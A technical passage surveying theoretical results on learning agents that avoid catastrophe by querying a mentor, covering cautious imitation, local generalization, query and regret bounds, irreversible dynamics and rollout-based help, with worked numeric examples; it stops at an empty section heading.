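The imitator has a prior over possible mentor policies. At each step, it ranks them by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any remaining policy gives that action, and takes the action with that probability. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the probability left over. If two policies remain, and one gives two actions probabilities of 0.7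 and 0.3 while the other gives them 0.5 each, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and queries the mentor with probability 0.2.

Let θₜ be the probability of a query at step t, A the number of actions and w the prior probability of the true mentor policy. The bound on queries is

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ A·(24/w + 12)/α³.

The number of queries may still grow without limit. For example, if θₜ were 1/√t at every step, the sum of cubes would stay below 3, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in a million steps. The bound implies that the expected number of queries grows no faster than the ⅔ power of the number of steps.

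With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy stays among those that the imitator considers, so α should be much smaller than w. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether it is necessary.

Their simulation needed far fewer queries than the theorem allows. An imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, with 531,441 possible mentor policies and α = 10⁻¹⁴. A client would quit after recommendations that clearly did not fit their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator queried the mentor 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length.

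The imitator is safe because it underestimates probabilities. As long as the mentor's true policy remains among those it considers, it is never more likely to take an action unaided than the mentor would be. When the actions the mentor takes on request are included, each action is at most 1 + θₜ times as likely as it would be if the mentor always acted. These factors multiply over time. Cohen and colleagues derive a limit on the probability of any bad event, but it is useful only for events that the mentor would practically never cause. Even with two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the limit falls below 1 only if the mentor's probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻⁴⁶¹.

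These results about events also assume that the world reacts the same way to the imitator as to the mentor. This assumption fails if a client accepts advice from a person but ignores the same advice from a machine.

Letting the imitator follow any policy that is harmless by itself would reduce the number of queries, but the imitator could then combine actions from different policies into a harmful sequence. Suppose one pharmacist always treats an illness with drug A and another always uses drug B, and the two drugs are poisonous together. An imitator that doesn't know which pharmacist it is copying might give a patient drug A on Monday and drug B on Tuesday. The rule of taking the lowest probability prevents this while both policies remain under consideration, because each policy gives the other's drug a probability of 0, so the imitator has to ask.

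### When the prior is wrong or too large

These agents use their hypotheses to judge what they don't know, so an agent has no reason to ask when all its hypotheses share a mistake. Suppose pressing the useful button twice within a second wrecks the machine, and none of the six hypotheses allows for this. The mentor always waits between presses. After one demonstration, Kosoy's learner is certain that the button is safe, and it may press it twice in quick succession. All the theorems therefore assume that the truth is among the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often infeasible, because a model of a person never matches the person exactly.

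A designer can make the assumption safer by widening the set of hypotheses, but this weakens the guarantees. An MDP with ten states and four actions has 10⁴⁰ possible transition functions, even if we count only deterministic ones. Kosoy's regret bound is proportional to N^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, so for this set it contains a factor of 10⁶⁰. Kosoy leaves bounds that depend on the number of states and actions to future work. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world-model that a program can describe, which makes their assumption almost harmless. A common prior for such sets halves a program's weight with each extra bit of length. If the shortest program for the mentor's policy has 100 bits, w is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bound on the imitator's queries contains a factor of about 10¹²⁰.

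It can help to have the mentor take every action at first. If each step rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, the weight of the true one doubles each time, and 20 steps raise it from one in a million to nearly 1. But if each step rules out only one hypothesis among a million, the weight hardly changes. The designer also has to set α or β without knowing the true hypothesis's weight, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it.

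A mentor can supply knowledge that the designer could not easily write into a prior. In one result in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the mentor has only beliefs about the environment, and the learner eventually does about as well as those beliefs allow. But the learner also inherits the mentor's errors, so if the mentor wrongly believes that an action is harmless, the learner may take it.

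The posterior is another obstacle, because each agent has to update the probability of every hypothesis, and all but the imitator also have to plan under many of them. Cohen and Hutter accept that this is intractable in general. Restricting the imitator to programs that run in linear time makes its policy computable in principle, but there are still about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will preserve the agent's caution, and Cohen and colleagues think that a close approximation to the mentor may be enough if it also rarely causes bad events. Neither paper proves this, which is one reason to look for methods that don't need a prior over worlds.

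## Can an agent avoid catastrophe while asking a mentor less and less?

A learner needs no prior over worlds if it can tell whether its situation resembles one in which it has already seen the mentor act. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues develop this idea with a learner that measures distances between situations and asks for help when no relevant example is close enough.

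### Surviving every step

At each step t, the learner sees an input xₜ, such as an X-ray, and either takes an action yₜ or queries the mentor. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of all T payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

The learner never observes these payoffs. A driver who runs a red light and gets home unharmed doesn't find out whether the risk was 1% or 40%. The learner's only feedback comes from its queries.

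An adversary chooses the inputs and may change the payoffs from step to step. The mentor follows a fixed policy πᵐ. This policy may be imperfect, but its payoff never falls below some μ₀ above zero. Plaut and colleagues argue that μ₀ should be close to 1 in any high-stakes application, and that people should perhaps avoid applications that have no such mentor.

Regret R is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival on these inputs minus the logarithm of the learner's, so the learner's chance is e^(−R) times the mentor's. The logarithm matters over long runs. A mentor that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 0.00005 chance of surviving 10,000 steps. If regret were the plain difference between the two chances, a learner certain to cause a catastrophe would have a regret of only about 0.00005, a near-perfect score, whereas its logarithmic regret is infinite.

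The goal is subconstant regret, with the number of queries growing more slowly than T.

### Local generalization

To learn anything about a new input from old ones, the learner needs an assumption that connects them. Plaut and colleagues treat inputs as points in n-dimensional space and assume that, for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two points. They call this *local generalization*. Both payoffs on the left concern the same situation x. One is for the action the mentor would take there, the other for the action the mentor takes in x′. If the mentor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. With L = 0.01 per millimetre, copying the mentor's decision would add at most 0.001 to the risk.

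Whether local generalization holds depends on the mentor as well as the environment. Suppose a robot moves towards a staircase in steps of 5 cm, so a step forward is fatal if the edge is less than 5 cm away. The risk of stepping forward jumps from 0 to 1 at that distance. But if the mentor never steps forward within 20 cm of the edge, every position where it steps forward is at least 15 cm from any position where that step would be fatal. Local generalization then holds with L = 1/15 per centimetre. If the mentor stepped forward wherever it was safe, there would be no gap between the safe steps it took and the fatal ones, and no finite L would be enough.

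A bad mentor can break the local generalization assumption even when each action's risk is the same for every input. Suppose one action is always 100% safe and another always 50% safe, and the mentor takes the safe one for inputs below 0.5 and the risky one above. A learner at 0.499 that copies what the mentor did at 0.501 halves its chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization holds with the constant 2L if the mentor always takes the safest action and each action's payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The mentor's action at x′ is at least as safe there as any other. Moving from x′ to x can lower that action's payoff by at most L·‖x − x′‖ and raise another action's payoff by at most the same amount, so copying the mentor's action at x loses at most 2L·‖x − x′‖.

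### Too few queries

Local generalization and a perfect mentor do not make a learner safe if it rarely asks. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and draw inputs uniformly from it. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is also safe at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, which is as low as local generalization allows. Its average payoff is 1 − L/(4f). The learner finds out nothing about the other sections by asking in one.

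Suppose T is 1,000,000, f is 10,000 and L is 1. A learner that guesses wrongly in half the sections takes the wrong action about 500,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. These risks add up to 12.5, so the learner survives with probability e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million, while the mentor always survives.

The number of sections can't be too small or too large. The table shows the approximate outcome for a learner that makes 100 queries in a million steps.

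| Sections f | Sections without a query | Learner's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 1 in 10⁴⁹ |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | about 4 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 999,900 | 88% |

With 100 sections, the learner can learn everything by making one query in each. With a million, it knows almost nothing, but the sections are so narrow that a wrong action does hardly any harm. The number of sections therefore has to be greater than the number of queries but well below T.

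For a learner that makes Q queries on average, Plaut and colleagues choose about √(QT) sections and prove that its worst-case regret is at least of order

L·√(T/(Q + 1)).

This grows without limit whenever Q grows more slowly than T. For example, a learner that makes √T queries has about a 32% chance of surviving this construction over 10,000 steps, but only about a 4 in a million chance over 100 million steps. A learner that queries its mentor at one step in ten keeps about a three-quarters chance of surviving however long it runs, but it never becomes independent of the mentor.

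The formal proof uses cruder constants than these estimates, so for 10,000 sections and 100 queries it shows only that the chance of survival is very likely below about 46%. It still proves that, for any learner whose query rate goes to zero, the worst-case chance of survival goes to zero as T grows.

### Mentors whose policy can be learned

The mentor's answers in this construction follow no pattern that the agent could learn. They can be combined in any way across the f sections, so the class of possible mentor policies has VC dimension f, which increases with the horizon. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class Π that can be learned in ordinary online learning, where errors do no lasting damage. They require either that Π has finite Littlestone dimension d, or that it has finite VC dimension d and the inputs are *σ-smooth*.

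In the smooth case, the adversary chooses a distribution for each input instead of the exact input. If U is the uniform distribution over the input space, a distribution D is σ-smooth when

D(S) ≤ U(S)/σ for every set S of inputs.

With σ = 1, every input is uniformly random. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can draw all inputs from a chosen 1% of the space, but can't concentrate them further. The adversary may change the distribution at every step in response to what has happened.

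Smoothness prevents an adversary from making a threshold on a continuous scale unlearnable by endlessly halving the interval where it could lie. Once the learner has narrowed that interval to one millionth of the scale, an input from a 0.01-smooth distribution has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling inside it.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The algorithm combines Hedge, a standard online learner, with a check for unfamiliar situations. Hedge keeps a weight for each of finitely many candidate policies and lowers the weights of those that prove wrong. Since Π may be infinite, the designer first replaces it with a finite list. If Π has VC dimension d, a list of at most (41/ε)^d policies contains one that differs from the mentor's on at most a fraction ε of the input space. If Π has Littlestone dimension d, a list of at most (eT/d)^d policies contains one that agrees with the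 mentor on all T inputs.

At each step, the learner proceeds roughly as follows:

1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), query the mentor regardless of the situation, and lower the weight of every listed policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy from the list with probability proportional to its weight. Its action is the proposal.
3. Among the stored examples, find the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If none is within a distance of ε^(1/n), query the mentor and store the situation with the answer.
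4. If there is one within that distance, take the proposed action.

The examples in step 3 have to match the proposed action as well as the situation. If the proposal is to ignore a 3.1 mm spot, a stored case in which the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot supports it, but one in which the mentor ordered a biopsy for a 3 mm spot doesn't, however similar the two X-rays are.

### Few errors, each of them small

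Hedge limits how often the learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action. With random queries at rate p, the expected number of such errors exceeds that of the best policy on the list by at most the logarithm of the list's length divided by p². For a class of VC dimension d, this gives at most

εT·(d·ln(41/ε) + 1/σ)

errors in total. The last part is there because even the best listed policy may differ slightly from the mentor's.

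The familiarity check limits the harm from each error. If the learner acts without asking the mentor, it has a stored example within distance ε^(1/n) in which the mentor took the same action. By local generalization, the learner's payoff is at most L·ε^(1/n) below the mentor's. Multiplying the two bounds limits the total expected loss.

The table assumes a perfect mentor who decides by a threshold between 0 and 1, uniform inputs, and L = 1. The designer sets ε = T^(−2/3), as in the theorem below for one dimension.

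| Horizon T | Expected errors, at most | Added risk per error, at most | Chance of survival, at least | Steps with a query, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1,400 | 1 in 10,000 | 87% | 12% |
| 10⁹ | 18,500 | 1 in a million | 98.2% | 3.4% |
| 10¹² | 231,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99.8% | 1.0% |

The number of errors grows with the horizon, but the risk from each error falls faster than the number grows, because the learner applies a stricter standard for what counts as familiar when the horizon is longer.

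Both parts are needed. Without the familiarity check, a learner that made 1,400 errors with a 1% risk each would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. With the check but no limit on errors, each of the million steps could add a risk of 1 in 10,000, and those risks would add up to 100.

A designer who can allow more queries can make ε smaller. Over a million steps, reducing ε from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowers the bound on total expected loss from 0.14 to 0.0016, but the learner may then have to query the mentor at about half of all steps.

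### The bounds in general

In the August 2025 version of the paper, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)) for inputs with n dimensions. With two actions, expected regret is then at most of order

(dL/(σμ₀))·T^(−1/(2n+1))·log T,

and the expected number of queries is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))·((d/σ)·log T + E[Dⁿ]),

where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs in the run. When Π has finite Littlestone dimension, σ drops out of both bounds. For more than two actions, the learner runs one copy of the algorithm per action, each predicting whether the mentor would take that action, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

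The query bound required a new argument because situations in which the learner asks out of unfamiliarity can lie close together. Spacing alone therefore doesn't limit their number. For example, the learner may propose a biopsy right next to a stored case where the mentor ignored the spot, and it has to ask if it has no nearby biopsy case. Plaut and colleagues instead count the queries in two groups. If the proposal was wrong, the query is one of the errors they have already bounded. If it was right, the situation must be more than ε^(1/n) from every earlier one in the same group with the same action, and only a limited number of such situations can fit into the space.

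This argument allows an unbounded input space, but the number of queries depends on how much of that space the learner visits. In one dimension, the query rate still goes to zero if the range of inputs grows more slowly than T^(1/3). If the range grows faster, the learner may have to keep asking.

The dependence on the dimension n is a more serious limitation. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)). With one dimension, it takes a million steps for that share to fall to 10%. With ten dimensions it takes 10⁴² steps, and an X-ray image has far more than ten dimensions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues describe exponential dependence on dimension as typical of online learning in metric spaces. Kosoy's delegative learner avoids it, but only by assuming finitely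 many states.

The learner doesn't need to know L or σ. It doesn't need to know T in advance either, because it can start with a short horizon and double it whenever it reaches the end. But a designer who doesn't know L can't tell how safe the learner is. In the example with a million steps, raising L from 1 to 100 raises the bound on total loss from 0.14 to 14, which guarantees practically nothing. The learner would behave the same way in both cases, since it never observes a payoff. With L = 100, the horizon would have to be about 10¹² steps to bring the bound down to 0.23.

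One advantage of never observing payoffs is that nobody has to specify what counts as a catastrophe. The learner's behaviour depends only on the inputs and the mentor's answers, so the bounds hold simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization.

### Does the designer know what kind of mentor it is?

The theorem assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy that belongs exactly to Π. A human mentor may not fit any simple class, and may also answer differently when tired.

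The bounds above give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose the best policy in Π disagrees with the mentor at 1% of steps. Over a million steps, this adds 10,000 possible errors. The familiarity check still limits the risk from each to 1 in 10,000, so the bound on total loss rises by 1, and the guaranteed chance of survival falls from 87% to about 32%. Over a billion steps, the same disagreement adds 10 to the bound. The learner's guarantee now gradually weakens over time instead of improving.

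A broader policy class is more likely to contain the mentor's policy, but it has a larger d. Regret grows only in proportion to d, but the computing time becomes prohibitive because the algorithm has to consider every listed policy at each update. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the upper bound on the list's length is about 10⁵⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues hope to use faster methods from standard online learning, which replace the list with a few calls to an optimisation routine.

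They leave open whether finite VC dimension is enough when an adversary chooses the exact inputs. They use a second algorithm, for one-dimensional inputs, to show that it is enough for some classes, including thresholds. This algorithm divides the input range into intervals, or "buckets", of length 1/g. It asks the mentor about the first input in each bucket and repeats the answer for later inputs there. After T/g steps in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in each half.

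The learner can err only in a bucket where the mentor's action changes. It uses such a bucket at most T/g times before splitting it, and each error there costs at most L/g. After the first split the maximum cost is half as large, then a quarter, and so on. Each point at which the mentor changes its action therefore adds at most

(T/g)·(L/g)·(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2LT/g²

to the total loss. For a single threshold between 0 and 1, with a million steps, L = 1 and g = 10,000, the loss is at most 0.02, and the learner makes at most 50,000 queries.

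In standard online learning, the adversary can defeat the learner by halving endlessly because every error counts the same. Here, each halving brings the input closer to the point where the mentor's action changes, so errors become less and less dangerous. If the learner has a mentor and similar situations carry similar risks, catastrophic risk does not make every problem harder.

### When similar situations are not similarly safe

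Without local generalization, the task is impossible even with a simple policy class and uniformly random inputs. Plaut and colleagues again divide the scale from 0 to 1 into f sections. The mentor takes action 1 in one randomly chosen section and action 0 everywhere else, and any deviation from the mentor's action is fatal. The policy class is simple because each policy is an interval, and the class of all intervals has a VC dimension of 2.

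Suppose a learner makes 1,000 queries in a million steps and there are about 31,600 sections. The chance that it ever queries in the special section is at most 3.2%. About 32 inputs fall in that section, and if the learner always takes action 0 where it hasn't asked, it dies at one of them. If it instead tries action 1 in another section, it dies there. Its chance of survival is therefore little more than 3%. Yet the class is easy to learn in the ordinary sense, and a learner that always took action 0 would be right in more than 99.99% of cases.

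Plaut and colleagues argue that local generalization can hold even when a danger has a sharp boundary, as real dangers often do, because it depends on how the inputs are encoded. For example, the risk from a spot on an X-ray might jump as soon as it exceeds 3 mm. A simple encoding by size fails in this case, but a better one would place a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart, because they are not really similar. The learner only needs a way to find the distance to the nearest stored example with the same action, which they consider easier than constructing the encoding itself.

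This reply shifts much of the difficulty to whatever supplies the distances. For a 3.1 mm spot to count as unlike a 3 mm spot, the distances would have to reflect the medical fact that the risk jumps between those sizes, and the learner was supposed to get such facts from the mentor. The reply is stronger where the mentor keeps a margin of safety, such as stopping the robot 20 cm from the stairs, because an ordinary measure of distance is then good enough.

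Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method would have little practical use without a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have developed many out-of-distribution detection methods, which flag inputs unlike those in a system's training data. It is an open question whether the distances these methods measure satisfy local generalization.

### Extending the method

The 2024 proof applies to one algorithm, built on Hedge. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues prove the result for any underlying learner that meets certain conditions. They convert an algorithm that sees the right answer at every step into one that sees it only when it asks, then add the familiarity check so that it avoids catastrophe. A designer could therefore replace Hedge with a learner better suited to a particular policy class without proving safety from scratch.

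The guarantee compares the learner with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, including those that the learner's own actions have brought about, so it can miss the harm of entering a situation the mentor would have avoided. Suppose a self-driving car takes a mountain pass in a snowstorm, while its mentor would have chosen the valley road. Turning onto the pass is not dangerous in itself, so the learner loses nothing at that step. On the pass, even the mentor would be only 99% safe at each step. A learner that then drives exactly as the mentor would has no regret, although its chance of surviving 500 such steps is below 1%.

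The lower limit μ₀ on the mentor's payoff rules out situations in which even the mentor would be helpless, but not situations much worse than those the mentor would have reached. In the later paper, which also considers reward, the mentor gets a separate run from the same starting state.

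## Can the agent also earn high reward when actions are irreversible?

A guarantee that compares the learner and its mentor in the same situations can miss a mistake that leads the learner into worse situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues compare the two on separate runs and count reward as well as safety. They prove that a learner can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor, even when some actions are irreversible, while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states.

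### Two separate runs

The learner gets no resets and starts with no knowledge of the environment. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it and learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states because a real machine never meets exactly the same situation twice. With finitely many states, a learner with enough time could ask the mentor about each one once.

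Regret here is how much less the agent earns than the mentor would on a separate run from the same starting state. The mentor need not be optimal, so an agent that matches a mentor earning 0.3 per step has no regret, even if 0.9 is possible. Kosoy's delegative learner can outperform its mentor, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses.

Local generalization now has to cover the effects of actions. If the learner in state s copies what the mentor does in a nearby state s′, the probabilities of the next state must be almost the same as if it had taken the mentor's action for s:

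TV(P(s, πᵐ(s)), P(s, πᵐ(s′))) ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

Here P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states.

This condition is easier to meet when actions have slightly random effects. Suppose a robot's wheels slip, so each command takes it to a random point on a one-metre stretch of floor. If the stretches for two commands are offset by 1 cm, the total variation distance between the commands' outcomes is only 0.01. If the wheels never slipped, the two commands would lead to different points, and the distance would be 1, the maximum. In an environment without randomness, any two states where the mentor's actions have different effects must therefore be at least 1/L apart.

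The proof consists of three reductions, each of which carries a guarantee for an easier problem over to a harder one.

### From constant feedback to occasional queries

The starting point is an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and hears the right answer after every prediction. To save queries, the new learner asks the mentor with probability k/T at each step, regardless of the state, and shows the original algorithm only the steps on which it asked. If the original algorithm makes at most M(k) errors in k steps, the new learner makes on average k queries and at most

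(T/k)·M(k)

errors in T steps. The learner settles on its prediction before it decides at random whether to ask, so the steps with queries are a fair sample of all steps.

For example, suppose the mentor follows one of 1,024 possible limits. The halving algorithm makes at most ten errors if it is given the mentor's answer at every step. A learner that asks on 10,000 of a million steps gets the answer on one step in a hundred, so it makes at most 1,000 errors on average.

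For a class of policies with Littlestone dimension d, M(k) is at most d. If the class has VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth, M(k) is of order d·log k + 1/σ. Both bounds require the mentor's policy to belong to the class. Without this assumption, the usual bound on regret is of order √k, which is too large for the rest of the proof. With that bound, if states have two or more dimensions, no choice of settings would make both the guaranteed risk and the query rate go to zero.

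### From few errors to little risk

Plaut and colleagues add the familiarity check from their 2024 paper to limit the harm from each remaining error. The symbol ε now stands for the greatest distance at which a stored example counts as familiar.

They measure the remaining danger by the *additive catastrophe regret*:

E[Σ μₜ(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ)) − Σ μₜ(sₜ, aₜ)],

where μₜ is again the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t. They interpret this sum as the total amount of irreversible damage. It contains no logarithms, so the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe may be zero in some states. If the underlying algorithm makes at most M errors, the additive catastrophe regret is at most LεM, because the check limits the added risk from each error to Lε.

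The check sometimes overrules the underlying algorithm, so the states that follow result from an action the algorithm did not choose. The algorithm's error bound still holds because it covers every way an adversary could pick the states, including this one. For this argument to work, the learner keeps a separate record of what the algorithm would have done and bases its later predictions on that record.

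### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much as its mentor. This is true even though a robot that stands still can be perfectly safe and earn nothing, because the guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function μ that satisfies local generalization. In the proof, they can therefore choose what counts as a catastrophe after the run.

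If the self-driving car's mentor would choose the valley road in a snowstorm, we can count any next state off that road as a catastrophe at that step. Turning onto the mountain pass then adds 1 to the catastrophe regret, so if that regret is at most 0.03, the car makes this turn with a probability of at most 3%. The robot that stands still fails for the same reason if its mentor would have moved.

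The formal proof splits regret into two parts. With s′ₜ for the mentor's states and sₜ for the learner's, it equals

E[Σ r(s′ₜ, πᵐ(s′ₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ))] + E[Σ r(sₜ, πᵐ(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

The first expectation is the loss from being in worse states, and the second is the loss from taking worse actions in those states. Suppose the mentor earns 0.9 per step in the valley but would earn 0.3 on the pass, where the learner earns 0.25. If the learner spends 1,000 steps on the pass, it loses 600 from being there instead of in the valley and 50 from acting worse there than the mentor would.

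If rewards satisfy local generalization, the proof can use the reward function as the payoff function. The loss from worse actions is then an additive catastrophe regret, so it is at most C, the bound on that regret.

For the loss from worse states, let Δₜ be the largest difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of being in any given set of states at step t. The argument has four steps:

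1. Both runs start from the same state, so Δ₁ is 0.
2. If the learner acted as the mentor would at step t, the difference could not grow, because applying one rule to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. It can therefore grow only by the amount that the learner's own choice changes the probabilities of the next state.
3. For each step, take the set of next states whose probability falls most because of the learner's choice, and count landing outside this set as a catastrophe. The changes in step 2 then add up to the catastrophe regret for this payoff function, which is at most C. The condition on total variation ensures that the payoff function satisfies local generalization.
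4. So Δₜ never exceeds C. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner's states cost it at most C per step, or TC in total.

Adding the two parts gives

Regret(T) ≤ (T + 1)·C.

The factor T is there because one bad step can spoil all later ones. A learner with a 3% chance of entering Hell on the first step has a catastrophe regret of about 0.03, but over a million steps it loses about 30,000 units of reward on average. If C stayed at 0.03 as the horizon grew, the average loss could remain 3% of the total reward. Sublinear regret therefore requires subconstant catastrophe regret, meaning that C must approach zero as the horizon grows.

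Plaut and colleagues also show that rewards needn't satisfy local generalization; only the effects of actions have to be similar in similar states. A wrong action reduces immediate reward by at most 1, so M errors reduce it by at most M, and total regret is at most M + TC.

### What the bounds amount to

For states with n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set the number of random queries to k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and the familiarity threshold to ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). Regret is then at most of order

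L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of queries is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]),

where D is the greatest distance between any two states in the run. If the policy class has Littlestone dimension d, the terms with σ disappear, as in the earlier paper.

The table follows the argument for one dimension and a million steps, ignoring constants and all factors other than powers of T.

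| Quantity | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor queries | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| Errors | T^(1/4) | 32 |
| Added risk per error | T^(−1/2) | 0.001 |
| Additive catastrophe regret | T^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| Lost reward | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |

The learner makes only about 32 errors. Nearly all of the lost reward comes from the small chance that one of them leaves it in a worse state for the rest of the run.

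The bounds get much worse as the number of dimensions grows. The last column of the next table assumes that the learner makes ten decisions per second.

| Dimensions | Queries in a million steps | Steps until the query rate is 1% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ | 4 months |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² | 3,200 years |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10³⁵ years |

Extra dimensions weaken the guarantee even though the learner makes more queries. With ten dimensions, it queries on about 53% of a million steps, yet the bound on catastrophe regret is also about 0.53. The familiarity threshold is 0.28, so if every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, a stored example can differ from the present state by more than a quarter of the range in one coordinate and still count as familiar.

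The constants in the regret bound matter even in one dimension. If the mentor decides by a single threshold, with L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the constants from the proof give a regret bound of about 890,000 over a million steps, when the most anyone could earn is a million. The bound falls below a tenth of the maximum reward only after about 40 billion steps.

Setting k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)) would improve both bounds, because the same proof then gives each an exponent of 2n/(2n+1). In one dimension, this reduces the number of queries from 32,000 to 10,000 and the regret bound from 890,000 to about 280,000. In ten dimensions, it reduces the number of queries only from about 534,000 to 518,000.

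Much of the difficulty seems to come from the number of dimensions rather than the danger. Plaut and colleagues point out that in 2012 Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), for MDPs with infinitely many states in which every mistake is recoverable. In both settings, the learner has to gather experience throughout an n-dimensional space. Permanent mistakes do not raise the exponent if a mentor is available to prevent most of them.

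### Asking what would happen

A helper can also show the learner the consequences of a plan instead of recommending an action. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) studies a learner that chooses a policy and requests a *rollout*, which shows the transitions that would follow if it used that policy. The cleaning robot could request a rollout of sweeping the edge of the stairs and see that it would fall, without having to try it.

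Their algorithm requests rollouts only when it needs them. In a large class of multichain MDPs, its "active regret" over T steps is of order √T, and it needs on the order of log T rollout transitions. Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps has a regret of 1,000 and uses 14 rollout transitions. Lengthening the run to a trillion steps only doubles the number of transitions, while T^(3/4) becomes about 32,000 times as large. In grid-world experiments, the algorithm outperformed Rmax and UCRL, another standard algorithm that explores optimistically.

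The bounds hold under different conditions, so these figures don't show that rollouts are a better form of help. Maillard and his co-authors assume finitely many states, and Plaut and colleagues note that the resulting regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Dividing each of ten dimensions into ten intervals gives ten billion states, so extra dimensions again make the bound much larger. The bound also contains a quantity, γ*, that depends on the particular environment and on how bad its irreversible actions can be, whereas the bound of Plaut and colleagues covers the worst environment that meets their assumptions.

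A mentor has to know what to do but doesn't have to predict the result of every alternative. A helper who supplies rollouts must be able to show what the learner's policy would do, for example with an accurate simulator, even without knowing a good policy. Such a simulator is hard to obtain for a surgical robot, but a surgeon who can demonstrate the next step may already be in the room.

### Limits of the result

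Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the detector wrongly classifies the situation as familiar on 1% of the 32 steps where the learner would choose the wrong action. The learner then makes 0.32 errors on average, with no limit on the harm they cause. If each could be fatal, the bound on catastrophe regret rises from 0.03 to about 0.35, and the bound on lost reward rises from 32,000 to about 350,000.

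The learner must also observe the complete state. A human driver may slow down after hearing a siren that the car's sensors can't detect. The sensor readings are the same as in a situation where the driver kept going, so the distance between the two situations is 0. Local generalization then requires the two actions to have the same effects, which they don't.

Computation remains an obstacle, as in the earlier paper. The list of candidate policies can now contain up to (41T)^d entries. For a million steps, that is 41 million entries when d is 1 and about 10⁷⁶ when d is 10.

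The algorithm also starts without any examples, although many real mentors have left records of their work. Plaut and colleagues expect that such records could greatly reduce the number of queries, since the learner would no longer need to cover the whole space by asking the mentor. But the records would have to include situations close to those the learner will meet. Covering a unit square at intervals of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, while covering a ten-dimensional unit cube the same way takes about 10²⁰. Records are therefore most useful if real situations occupy only a small part of the space.

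Finally, only the mentor's answers affect the learner's behaviour, so it learns nothing from its own bad experiences. A car using this algorithm would not drive more carefully after scraping a kerb, whereas people tend to be more careful with food after recovering from serious food poisoning.

### Attempts to remove these limits

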